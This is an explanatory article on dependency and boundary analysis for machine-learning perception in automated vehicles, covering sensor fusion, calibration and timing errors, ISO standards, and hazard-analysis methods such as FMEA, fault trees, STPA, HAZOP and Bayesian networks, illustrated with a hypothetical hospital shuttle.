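# Dependency and boundary analysis for machine-learning perception systems

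## What does a machine-learning perception system depend on?

A perception system is the part of an automated vehicle that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as where the road runs, what is on it, and how fast and in which direction each object is moving. Other software uses that description to steer and brake. Much of the perception is typically done by neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from labelled examples rather than following rules written by an engineer. Drones, aircraft and trains also use perception systems, but most of the published evidence comes from road vehicles.

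A dependency is anything whose failure or change can alter the perception system's output. Examples include the camera, the file that records the camera's exact angle, the boxes that annotators drew around people in the training images, and the height of the sun. Dependency analysis traces these influences through the system. Boundary analysis looks for the point at which conditions become too poor for the output to support safe driving. It starts from the list of dependencies because one of them, such as fog in front of the lidar or darkness in front of the camera, usually sets the limit.

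A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers around a hospital campus at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). It has three forward-facing sensors: a camera, a lidar and a radar. A pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead, and the shuttle has to detect that person in time to stop.

### From the pedestrian to the planner

Daylight reflects off the pedestrian's coat and passes through the camera's lens and a mosaic of colour filters onto an image sensor. A processor then turns the raw values into a picture. The picture is detailed but flat, so software can only estimate distances from it. The lidar sends out laser pulses and, in the common design, times their return. Light takes about 200 nanoseconds to reach an object 30 metres away and come back. Many such measurements make a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of points on the surfaces that the laser hit. The radar sends out radio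 waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and measures distance, direction and speed from the echoes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as largely immune to poor light and resilient in bad weather, but prone to ghost targets when the signal bounces off several surfaces on its way back.

The next steps are well documented for one real but unusual system. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the software of a driverless race car that competed in Abu Dhabi in 2025. The order of its processing steps carries over to a shuttle, but its performance figures do not, because it detects rival cars rather than people, in a sport where speeds approach 80 metres per second.

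All the sensors first need a common clock and a common geometry. The race car's sensors synchronise their clocks with the main computer over a network protocol. The team calibrates the sensors in advance, using a checkerboard pattern to measure each camera's internal properties, such as lens distortion, and printed markers to measure the cameras' positions relative to the lidars. Measuring these relative positions is called extrinsic calibration, which *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) defines as finding the rigid transformations (a shift and a rotation) between the sensors' coordinate systems.

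Each sensor then has its own detector. One neural network draws rectangles around cars in the camera images, and another places three-dimensional boxes in the lidar point cloud. The radar stage discards weak or implausible echoes and groups the rest by position and speed, without using machine learning.

Sensor fusion combines these detections into one estimate. To find out how far away the object in a camera rectangle is, the race car's software takes each lidar point and works out where it would land in the picture:

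$$p_{\text{cam}} = \text{distort}(K\,T\,p_{\text{lidar}},\ d)$$

Here $p_{\text{lidar}}$ is the point as the lidar measured it, $T$ is the shift and rotation from lidar to camera, $K$ is the camera's internal properties and $d$ is its lens distortion. Every quantity on the right-hand side except the lidar point comes from calibration. The software keeps the points that land inside the rectangle and takes their most common distance as the object's distance.

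Suppose the shuttle used the same method with an error of one degree in $T$. At 30 metres, this would shift the points sideways by about half a metre, roughly the width of a person. Most of the pedestrian's points would fall beside the rectangle and points from the wall behind would fall inside it, so the system would report a pedestrian at the distance of the wall even though both sensors were working correctly. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a review of detection methods, calls calibration and synchronisation an often overlooked part of getting fusion to work outside the laboratory.

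Timing errors do similar damage, and accurate clocks do not rule them out, because data can leave a sensor on time and still reach the network late. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this effect at Zoox, a robotaxi company, on the company's own recordings. When a fusion model trained on perfectly synchronised data received camera images that were 100 milliseconds old, its pedestrian recall, the share of real pedestrians it finds, fell from 37.6% to 5.7%. With no camera input at all, the same model still found 37.5%. Adding a small proportion of deliberately mistimed data to the training raised recall on the late images to 34.4%. This model merges the sensors' data inside the network, whereas the race car merges finished detections, so a shuttle with the race car's design would not necessarily suffer a drop of the same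 size.

A tracker links fused detections of the same object over time and estimates the object's position and velocity. Because each detection describes a past moment, the tracker of Malvezzi and colleagues rewinds its stored estimates to the time of the measurement, matches the detection there, and recalculates forward to the present. A delay of 100 milliseconds corresponds to 8 metres of travel at 80 metres per second, and to half a metre at the shuttle's speed.

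The tracker also has built-in assumptions about racing. It describes each rival's motion relative to a precomputed racing line, and it uses the race car's own velocity as the first guess for a newly detected car. This is sensible on a circuit, but it could mislead a shuttle that did the same for pedestrians. If the shuttle were travelling at 5 metres per second, its first few updates would treat a new pedestrian as moving ahead at that speed, and so predict that the shuttle would never reach them. Such assumptions belong on the list of dependencies as much as a lens does, and they are much harder to spot.

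The planner comes last. It receives the tracked objects and chooses a path and a speed.

### What developers fix in advance and what the shuttle meets on the road

Before the shuttle carries its first passenger, its developers settle the requirements, training data, labels, test data and initial calibration. The data does a job that written specifications do in ordinary software. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that data specifies the correct functioning of a learned component, and that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and point cloud.

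The same report lists ways this goes wrong. The training data may have gaps. Learning methods favour common cases over rare ones, and they pick up accidental patterns. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Annotators leave out boxes or misplace them. For the shuttle, the training images might contain few people in wheelchairs. If the test images have the same gap, the test score will stay high, and if the requirements don't mention wheelchair users, nobody has a reason to check for it.

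In operation, the shuttle depends on the health of its sensors, the weather and light, its map, and its computer, which is easy to overlook. The race car's camera network takes 4.5 milliseconds on average to process seven images on a particular high-end graphics processor; slower hardware would deliver the same detections later. Delays also vary with load. In a 30-minute log that Fan and colleagues recorded at a busy scene to stress the system, camera or lidar data was at times a full frame behind, or a tenth of a second at ten frames per second.

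Perception systems can depend on maps in unexpected places. The race car's radar stage discards every echo from outside the track boundaries, which requires knowing where the car is. A shuttle with a similar filter could discard echoes from a real pedestrian because its position estimate was a metre off or because builders had moved the kerb since the last survey. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists maps among the things to evaluate, along with the mounting of a sensor, which can allow vibration to affect its output, and the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera.

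The division is based on when someone sets a value, and a value set in advance can later become wrong. Vibration and heat shift sensors out of the alignment measured in the workshop. The world also changes after the training data is collected. Many detection datasets predate electric scooters, and Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, note that a network trained on those datasets would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians. Engineers call this difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use distribution shift.

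### Why the planner cannot check the picture

The planner normally works from a brief description of the pedestrian, consisting of a position, a velocity and perhaps a label, rather than from the image or the point cloud. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, conclude that the decision-making software has to treat this "world model" as the truth because it has no other source to check it against. If the pedestrian is missing from the world model, the shuttle will drive on even if the planner works flawlessly.

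The shuttle's three sensors correct one another, but only inside the perception system, which fuses their readings into a single answer. The rest of the shuttle has no second source to check that answer against. In a car with driver assistance, the driver is the second source, and the driver's eyes share nothing with the car's software. The shuttle has no driver, so its designers could add a separate perception channel, but that channel would have dependencies too, and it might share some of them with the first.

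A perception system can cause harm through a missed detection, where it fails to report an object that is present, or a false detection, where it reports an object that is not there. Molloy and McDermid give the example of a vehicle that brakes automatically for a nonexistent obstacle and is hit from behind. The system may also detect an object but misclassify it, so that the software predicts the wrong path for it. Molloy and McDermid cite this as one of the factors in the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona. The system's output always differs somewhat from the actual scene, because sensors have finite resolution and processing takes time. Safety analysis concentrates on differences large enough to cause harm. An error of ten centimetres in the pedestrian's position, for example, hardly matters to a shuttle 30 metres away.

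### Faults, insufficiencies and triggers

Road-vehicle engineers distinguish between a system that has broken and one that works as built but not well enough. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, such as a loss of power to the laser diode in the shuttle's lidar. A functional insufficiency is a limitation of a system that has no fault. Cameras perform poorly in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas, and the shuttle's camera may have this limitation even if it meets its data sheet. The limitation is harmless on most days. A triggering condition is the specific condition of a scene that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour, which here could be a low sun directly behind the pedestrian.

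Even then, harm does not necessarily follow. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a new kind of road sign that orders drivers to stop and was absent from a network's training data. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also orders a stop, the vehicle still stops and the error causes no harm. An analysis therefore has to follow an error through to the vehicle's behaviour.

Possenti and colleagues also apply the word "fault" to rain and glare, while acknowledging that the strict definition excludes them, and ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. The strict usage is practical because faults and conditions such as glare need different remedies. A spare lidar helps when a laser diode fails, but a spare camera of the same model doesn't help with glare if it points into the same sun.

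### The three standards

Which document applies also depends on this distinction. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as the dead diode, in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It does not cover how well a system performs when nothing has malfunctioned. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* states this exclusion explicitly. The draft is to replace the corresponding part of the published 2018 edition, and ISO opened a 12-week ballot on it on 14 October 2026.

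ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers problems such as a low sun. SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, including those of learned algorithms. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not cyberattacks. The 2022 edition remains in force, but ISO has marked it for revision, and work on a successor reached the working-draft study stage on 3 July 2026.

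ISO/PAS 8800, published as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to components that use AI. It gives developers guidance on datasets, testing, monitoring in the field and safety requirements for trained models. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and on 7 October registered two projects to replace it with full International Standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements.

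ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis for the whole vehicle to other standards. It assumes that somebody has already derived safety requirements for the system, and it requires developers to trace these down to the AI component. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) criticizes it for giving no specific method for doing so. A developer may know that the shuttle's network finds 95% of the pedestrians in a test set, but that figure alone doesn't show how often the shuttle will fail to brake. The missed 5% could be distant people whom the network finds a second later, or people directly in front of the bumper.

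### Two meanings of "boundary"

In safety engineering, "boundary" has two senses. One is the line around the system under analysis, which separates what engineers examine from what they take as given. ISO/PAS 8800, for example, covers AI components in the vehicle but not the development of AI components elsewhere. It also covers interactions between AI components inside and outside the vehicle if they can affect the vehicle's safety, which would include a roadside camera reporting pedestrians to the shuttle. Methods of hazard analysis, which search a system for ways it could cause harm, all start by drawing such a boundary.

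The other sense is the operating boundary, the limit of the conditions in which perception has proved good enough for safe operation. It differs from the closely related operational design domain (ODD). The engineering society SAE, whose definition the car industry commonly uses, defines the ODD as the conditions for which a driving automation system is specifically designed, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. Designers can write down these intended conditions without testing the system, but they need evidence to find the operating boundary. For example, the shuttle's ODD might include moderate rain, but tests might show that the shuttle starts to miss pedestrians in much lighter rain.

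Analysts who define the system too narrowly can miss a change in its operating boundary. Suppose the shuttle's camera sits behind the windscreen, but the analysts' list of components ends at the camera housing. A garage later replaces the windscreen with glass that scatters slightly more light. Nothing on the list has changed, but the system now fails to detect the pedestrian at higher sun angles than before.

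## How are the dependencies mapped?

A dependency graph helps engineers spot parts they might overlook, such as the windscreen. They start from an output, such as a pedestrian's reported position, and ask what could change it. They add each answer as a node with an arrow to whatever it influences, then ask the same question about that node. The position depends on the rectangle in the camera image, the rectangle depends on the image, and the image depends on the light that reaches the sensor, which depends on the lens, the windscreen and the sun.

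To draw the graph, engineers need the system's architecture, its data pipeline and help from some of the people who built them. In the finished graph, every dependency has a path to the output, and several functions share any dependency that has several paths. The arrows don't show how strong an influence is or under what conditions it matters, and the graph omits any node that nobody thought of.

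Molloy and McDermid drew a dependency diagram for an automated lane-keeping system. Its five levels are the service the driver buys, the capabilities it needs (such as tracking objects ahead), the functions behind each capability, the ways of implementing each function, and the data sources. Because the diagram is a tree, it repeats the forward-looking camera wherever it is used, including under locating objects, recognising lane markings and reading traffic signs. Merging the copies into one node would show how much of the system depends on that camera.

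Dependencies on the training data are harder to map. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023). One interviewee could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw their boxes to achieve that accuracy. An engineer can therefore know that labels influence braking without being able to quantify the dependency.

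### From component to effect, and from hazard to cause

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of components. For each one, engineers write down the ways it can fail, how each failure affects the next component and then the vehicle, and usually how someone would notice. If the laser diode in the shuttle's lidar loses power, the lidar delivers no points, fusion relies on the camera and radar, and the shuttle may find the pedestrian later. The result is a table with one row per failure mode.

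FMEA suits hardware, but it considers one failure at a time, so it reveals little about combinations of failures. It also assumes that something has failed, so the table omits the case of a working camera facing a low sun unless somebody adds a row for it. Engineers can widen the list of failures. Chambers (2025), in a presentation for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, proposes adding training-data contamination and adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a model). Engineers can also treat each step of the training pipeline as a component.

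Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. Engineers put one unwanted event at the top, such as "the world model has no pedestrian in the right place", and work down through its possible causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The main product is a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the top event. In a simplified tree for the shuttle, a badly wrong calibration would be a cut set on its own, while misses by the camera, lidar and radar would form a cut set only together. If the basic events are rare and independent, the probability of the top event is roughly

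$$P(\text{top}) \approx p_{\text{cal}} + p_{\text{cam}}\,p_{\text{lidar}}\,p_{\text{radar}}$$

Suppose each of three sensors independently misses the pedestrian one time in a hundred, and the calibration is badly wrong one time in ten thousand. All three sensors then miss together one time in a million, so bad calibration contributes a hundred times as much to the failure rate. Money for a fourth sensor would be better spent on improving the calibration.

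The arithmetic depends on accurate inputs, and a camera's chance of missing a pedestrian varies with conditions, unlike the fixed failure rate of a diode. It may be tiny at noon and large at dusk if the person is wearing a dark coat. The sensors' failures at dusk are not independent either. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) rate both fault trees and FMEA as weak at finding hazards that involve no fault and at analysing learned systems. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and their own method comes out best on almost every line of the table. The weakness is still real, because both methods were developed around components that break.

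### Control loops

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model. In that model, as summarised in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that are each working as designed. Analysts therefore study how the system is controlled rather than how its components break.

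Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a pedestrian, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the shuttle failing to keep a safe distance from people. Next they draw the control structure. In the shuttle, the planner sends commands to the brakes, and perception sends back information about the road. Above the planner there may be a remote operator, a maintenance team and a regulator. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that STPA encourages analysts to include such non-technical controllers.

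The analysts then go through every control action and ask whether a hazard could arise if it is absent, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or too short. For the shuttle, one unsafe control action would be "the planner does not command braking when a pedestrian is within stopping distance". Finally, they look for scenarios that could produce it, such as stale camera images or a tracker that assigns the shuttle's own speed to the pedestrian. An ordinary FMEA could easily miss the tracker scenario because no component has failed. The analysis produces a set of safety constraints, each traceable to a loss.

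STPA takes a lot of expert labour and handles perception coarsely. Its control diagram may show the whole perception system as one arrow labelled "feedback", so analysts learn that the feedback could be wrong but get little help in working out how. Molloy and McDermid accept it for the vehicle as a whole, but for sensing they prefer a method that follows the flow of information.

### HAZOP with guidewords for perception

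The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method that the chemical industry developed for pipework. A team takes a design parameter, such as the flow in a pipe, and combines it with a fixed list of guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For every combination, the team asks what could cause the deviation and what harm it could do. The guidewords lead the team to consider cases it would not have raised on its own.

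Molloy and McDermid divide an autonomous system into four parts: sense, understand, decide and act. They apply HAZOP to the world model, which passes from "understand" to "decide", to look for hazardous internal system states. In such a state, the system's model of its surroundings, or of itself, differs significantly from reality.

Molloy and McDermid drop two of the eleven classical guidewords, "before" and "after", because they care about what is in the world model, not the order in which it arrived. They give the other nine new meanings and add "intermittent", for objects that the system finds, loses and finds again. The table below uses their real cases where they exist and the shuttle example elsewhere.

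| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | The system misses a relevant element | Pedestrian hidden behind another at a crossing |
| More | It reports more elements than are relevant | An aircraft taxiing system picks up joins in the concrete as well as the painted lines |
| Less | It reports fewer elements than are relevant | Shuttle: two people from a group of five |
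| As well as | It reports something that is not there | A Tesla displays a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
| Part of | It misses an element of the scene that is there | Pedestrian partly behind a tree |
| Other than / instead | It puts an object in the wrong class | A Tesla takes the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign | Shuttle: a person walking away seems to approach |
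| Early | It identifies an object sooner than safety requires, and may react needlessly | Shuttle: braking for someone still far off |
| Late | It identifies an object too late for safe behaviour | Uber's test car in Tempe identified the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Intermittent | An element or its class comes and goes | The same car kept reclassifying her |

The Tempe case shows why analysts need to know the software as well as the guidewords. Uber's system threw away an object's movement history whenever it changed the object's class, so each reclassification also worsened the prediction of where the pedestrian was going. The cloud truck was probably harmless, because it would have vanished as the car drove on. Molloy and McDermid admit that the first five guidewords overlap and might be reduced to "false positive" and "false negative" with experience.

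The analysis groups failures by stage to find their causes. A sensor can be dead, degraded or malfunctioning, and the perception software can fail to detect the fault. The software can also overlook an object, detect it but reject it because it fits no class, misclassify it, or report an object that doesn't exist. At the next stage, two sensors may contradict each other, or the road that the vehicle detects may not match its map. The analysis represents a learned model by the errors it can make, so nobody has to explain the model's internal workings.

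The team analyzes one scenario at a time. It writes down the type of road, the goal, any weather restrictions, the event that starts the scenario, and what success and failure would look like. For each useful combination of parameter and guideword, it then fills in a row with the deviation, the hazard, the consequences in that situation, the causes, and a safety requirement if needed.

Molloy and McDermid analysed two parts of lane keeping. For a camera that keeps the car in the centre of its lane, they examined six quantities: the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position in the lane, its orientation, and the current and predicted curvature of the lane. For a radar that keeps the distance to the car ahead, they examined that distance, the relative speed, and the car's own speed and acceleration. The consequences of an error vary with the road. If the camera overestimates the drivable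 area, the car may end up on the hard shoulder on a motorway, or in a cycle lane or on the pavement in a town. If the radar overstates the distance to the car ahead, the vehicle follows too closely. If it understates the distance, the vehicle stays too far back and another car cuts into the gap.

One radar row, which applies "reverse" to distance, led directly to a safeguard. A reversed distance would mean that the car ahead was behind the sensor, which is physically impossible, so the software should reject the value and flag an error. Molloy and McDermid had previously analysed a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values. A missing collision warning should similarly lead to requirements for sensors that diagnose their own failures or for cross-checks between sensors.

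The tables also depend heavily on the analysts' attention. Environmental factors appear as a cause in 14 of the 26 camera rows and 5 of the 20 radar rows, which fits radar's better resistance to weather. But none of the ten camera rows on lane curvature lists an environmental cause, although fog that hides lane markings would presumably spoil a curvature estimate from the same image. Two rows in a supplementary table on emergency braking look swapped, because the table has the car braking too early when the distance to an obstacle is overstated, and that error would make it brake too late. The causes are also broad, and "incorrect interpretation of camera data", for example, covers nearly everything a neural network can get wrong.

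Molloy and McDermid answer the possible objection that competent designers would catch such problems anyway by pointing out that the problems have reached cars on the road. This shows that current practice misses some of them, but not that this HAZOP would catch them, since reports of those same malfunctions helped to determine the guidewords. Molloy and McDermid also analyse each sensor separately in their worked tables and leave failures common to several sensors to later research.

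### A lidar's limits as a network of probabilities

A HAZOP row can record that heavy occlusion, where one object hides another, causes missed detections, but not how often. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) provide such numbers with a Bayesian network, a dependency graph with a probability table attached to every node.

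Their network has seven nodes. Experts proposed that weather affects the state of the road and the illumination, and that these affect reflection. Reflection influences whether the lidar system misses an object, and so do occlusion and truncation (when part of the object lies outside the sensor's view). The seventh node is the result, a missed or a correct detection. The probability of any complete combination of states is the product of one term per node:

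$$\Pr(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr\big(X_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(X_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(X_i)$ stands for the parents of node $X_i$, the nodes whose arrows point to it. People draw the arrows, and data supplies the probabilities by simple counting. To estimate how likely state $x$ is when the parents are in state $u$, the researchers divide the number of cases with both by the number of cases with $u$:

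$$\theta_{x\mid u}=\frac{M[u,x]}{M[u]}$$

The data included about 20,000 instances and came from a car with four roof-mounted lidars, driven mostly on highways near Stuttgart. Because fog and occlusion matter more at a distance, Adee and colleagues divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and gave each cell its own copy of the network. The maps show fewer misses close to the car and more where other objects hide most of the target.

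The network also works backwards. An analyst can set the result to "missed" and calculate which conditions probably accompanied it. Take some invented numbers: one object in ten is largely hidden, and the lidar misses 40% of those but only 5% of the rest. Then

$$\Pr(\text{hidden}\mid\text{missed})=\frac{0.1\times0.4}{0.1\times0.4+0.9\times0.05}\approx0.47$$

Hidden objects make up 10% of all objects but 47% of the missed ones, which points to occlusion as a condition worth investigating.

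An analyst has to compare the result with how common the condition was overall. If 90% of the recordings were from daytime and light made no difference, 90% of the misses would still happen in daytime. Adee and colleagues conclude from maps of these backward probabilities that heavy occlusion has more impact on misses than daylight does. The conclusion is plausible, but the difference between each probability and the condition's overall share would be better evidence than the probability itself.

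The network predicted misses with an accuracy of 72% to 76%, depending on which condition the researchers supplied. This is hard to interpret because they give no baseline. If the lidar detected 75% of objects, always predicting "detected" would also be 75% accurate. They also say in one place that they evaluated the network on test data and in another that they used training data. They acknowledge that experts may leave out an influence, that rare but dangerous states such as tunnel lighting have few examples, and that test data from the same roads as the training data can inflate the result. The grid makes the shortage of examples worse. It divides an area reaching 140 metres ahead and behind and 50 metres to each side into 140 cells, so the average cell has fewer than 150 instances from which to fill all its tables.

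### The shuttle's dependencies in one table

The shuttle's designers could combine these methods in one table, taking the entries from the graph, the columns from FMEA and the deviations from the HAZOP guidewords. A shortened version might look like this.

| Dependency | Failure mode | Effect on perception | Effect on the shuttle | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the camera | Low sun behind the pedestrian | Camera detector misses the person | Brakes late, or not at all if the other sensors miss too | Look for overexposed image areas; compare with lidar |
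| Air in front of the lidar | Fog scatters the pulses | Fewer points on the person, more noise | Detects people at shorter range and brakes later | Monitor the noise in the returning light |
| Radar signal path | Echo bounces off a wall | Ghost object ahead | Brakes for nothing; a vehicle behind may hit it | Compare with camera and lidar; reject impossible values |
| Camera–lidar calibration | Vibration turns the camera by one degree | Person gets the distance of the wall behind | Brakes late | Check that lidar edges match image edges |
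| Timing | Overloaded computer delivers images 100 ms late | Fusion misplaces or loses the person | Brakes late or not at all | Compare capture time with arrival time |
| Training images | Few wheelchair users | Detector misses them or finds them late | May not brake for them | Compare the dataset with the ODD before release |
| Labels | Annotators skip half-hidden people | Detector learns to treat them as background | Brakes late when someone emerges from behind a van | Have a second annotator check a sample |
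| Map | Builders have moved the kerb | Radar filter discards real echoes | Loses the radar as a backup | Compare the mapped kerb with the detected one |

The lidar check comes from Molloy and McDermid, who point out that rain or fog changes the statistics of the light scattered back to the sensor. The training-image check follows a practice that an interviewee described to Habibullah and colleagues, in which engineers sort camera data by the conditions in the ODD and see which conditions are missing.

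The table lists no check on the training images or the labels that runs while the shuttle is driving. If the camera's detector cannot recognise a wheelchair user, it gives the same output as it would for an empty road. The lidar might still return points from the wheelchair, and software could flag a solid object that the camera has not identified, but only if the designers built the software to do so.

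Each row describes one problem and assumes everything else is normal. But fog affects the lidar and the camera at the same time, which undermines any check that compares the two. The table also gives a ghost echo the same weight as a missing wheelchair user, so the rows need a separate ranking before anyone can decide what to fix first.

### Do analysts find unknown conditions?

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. A hazard analysis should shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown, but there is little evidence on how well hazard analysis methods do this.

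*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees by having 21 students at the University of Stuttgart use them to identify software safety requirements. STPA was the most effective, followed by FMEA and then fault trees, but it also took the longest. The students had learnt the methods in tutorials, and the task did not involve learned perception, so the ranking may not hold for experienced engineers working on lidar. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) cites earlier work suggesting that regulation drives most professional hazard analysis, and that it is unclear how practitioners use the methods.

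Much of the work on triggering conditions refines what people already know. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) describes a database built on the lists in ISO 21448 and a British standard. It divides environmental conditions into weather and illumination, weather into rain, snow and fog, and each of those into light, medium and heavy. These categories help in planning tests, and the tests may reveal an unexpected failure in medium snow, but the database cannot represent a condition that fits none of them.

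HAZOP can produce a much larger list. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied it to computer vision to work out which situations test data should cover. They report that nine experts spent a year on it and produced over 900 entries. To check the entries, the researchers ran six popular algorithms that estimate depth from pairs of images. The algorithms performed worse than their average where the listed hazards occurred, so the entries are real difficulties. This check doesn't show how many difficulties are missing, and Elhosary (2024) lists among HAZOP's limitations that teams overlook hazards unrelated to any guideword and consider single events rather than combinations.

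The best evidence of discovery comes from analysing data before consulting experts. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), a statistical test picked out scenes in which known conditions did not seem to explain the system's performance, and experts then looked for a reason. The study ran separate tests for missed detections, occlusion and reflection. Experts named a new triggering condition in 33 of 62 scenes for missed detections, 65 of 121 for occlusion and 13 of 23 for reflection, or about 54% overall. The remaining scenes may have been picked out by chance, or they may contain conditions that the experts could not recognise. The named conditions also rest on expert opinion, so each is a hypothesis until someone varies it in a test.

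Language models could in principle widen the search, since they can do the repetitive work of filling in tables. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on STPA tasks, checked against existing analyses of real systems. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test with 3,000 industrial hazard analyses, all of vehicles that accelerate or pull when they shouldn't. Nine models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but the best scored 0.2 out of 1 at reconstructing the chain of causes in the given scene. The models often left out important details of the scene.

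The models also had to rate the risk on the ISO 26262 scale. The best score was 0.261, on a measure where 1 is perfect and rare ratings count as much as common ones. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of safety-relevant cases that they rated as needing no special safety measures from 14.9% to 41.0%. Stronger models have appeared since. However, a better score would not show whether a model can find unknown hazards, because both studies measure agreement with existing expert work and give no credit for finding a genuine hazard that the experts missed.

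Tetteh and colleagues try to make STPA with language models more thorough. Their program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination. But the program generates the slots from a control structure that the model also writes, so if the model omits a controller, the program creates no slots for it. The researchers also list known faults of such tools, including references to safety standards that don't exist and constraints too vague to test.

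Simulation can test a system without an expert's reference answers, because it shows directly whether the robot crashes. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) had one language model design obstacle courses for a simulated robot and another criticise them. The results of each run guided the next designs. These courses caused more failed runs and more collisions than randomly generated ones, though they covered a narrower range of layouts. They also exposed a perception weakness, as the robot had no rear-facing lidar and hit things when obstacles forced it to reverse.

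Part of the model's advantage over the random method may come from fuller rooms, which are harder to cross. The model usually chose the maximum permitted number of obstacles and targets, whereas the random method varied both. The model also worked within a space that people had defined, made up of obstacles and numbered floor tiles. Because the simulation settings it controlled did not include wet floors, it could find a bad arrangement of obstacles but could not reveal that wet floors confuse the lidar.

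### When one network does everything

The map so far has relied on separate stages, from detector to fusion to tracker to planner. An end-to-end system replaces them with a learned model that runs from sensor input to driving commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes such systems as simpler, with fewer components, but hard to interpret. The dependency graph therefore has fewer nodes, but much of the path between input and output is left unmapped.

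Molloy and McDermid apply their guidewords in this blank area. If the shuttle's network produced only steering and braking commands, it would not report pedestrians, so analysts would have no report to call "late" or "intermittent". They could still apply the guidewords to the commands and note that the shuttle braked late, but they would have much more trouble telling whether the network had failed to detect the pedestrian or had detected the person and responded wrongly.

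An end-to-end network still depends on lenses, weather, clocks and computing power, but some dependencies move from configuration files into what the network learns. In the race car's software, the angle between camera and lidar is a number in a file that an engineer can check. An end-to-end network may learn the usual camera angle from its training data. A bent bracket would then cause a distribution shift, and engineers would have no calibration file to correct.

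Kou and colleagues distinguish between a monolithic design, in which a single model turns sensor data into commands, and a modular one, which keeps recognisable parts for perception, navigation and planning but trains them together. For the modular design, they extend STPA to the parts of the model and the stages of development. They treat engineers who choose training scenes or configure validation tests as controllers whose actions can be unsafe. In a case study of a highway driving function, they list 14 representative unsafe actions, only three of which occur during deployment. Others include leaving high-contrast tunnel entrances out of the training scenes and training perception too poorly to detect small debris on the road. They suggest that the poor debris detection is caused by too few examples, poor labels, and a network design that handles small moving objects badly.

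Kou and colleagues argue that ordinary STPA would have missed most of these actions because it looks only at operation. People commonly use STPA that way, but the method has room for non-technical controllers such as training and oversight. They also did not have a separate team run ordinary STPA on the same function, so the size of the gain is unknown. Their inward extension needs named parts, which a monolithic network lacks. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) goes further and models the functions of individual network layers, with emergency braking as the example. This can only help if analysts can say what a layer does, and in a large network they often can't.

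Analysis of the vehicle's behaviour depends least on how the system is built. Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing hazards at that level first, before anyone decides on a design. In their example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles while a hidden pedestrian is about to step out. The hazardous behaviour is driving too fast to stop, whether the cause is a broken sensor, a weak detector or a single network that does everything. From this they derive a requirement that the training dataset contain labelled hidden areas. A monolithic network trained on recordings of human driving may have no such labels. Its developers would have to turn the requirement into data they can collect, such as enough recordings of drivers slowing down beside parked vans, and then test whether the network slows down too.

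## How do sensors fail?

Every perception system starts with sensor data, whether it has separate stages or a single network. An error from a faulty sensor therefore passes to every later step unless a check catches it.

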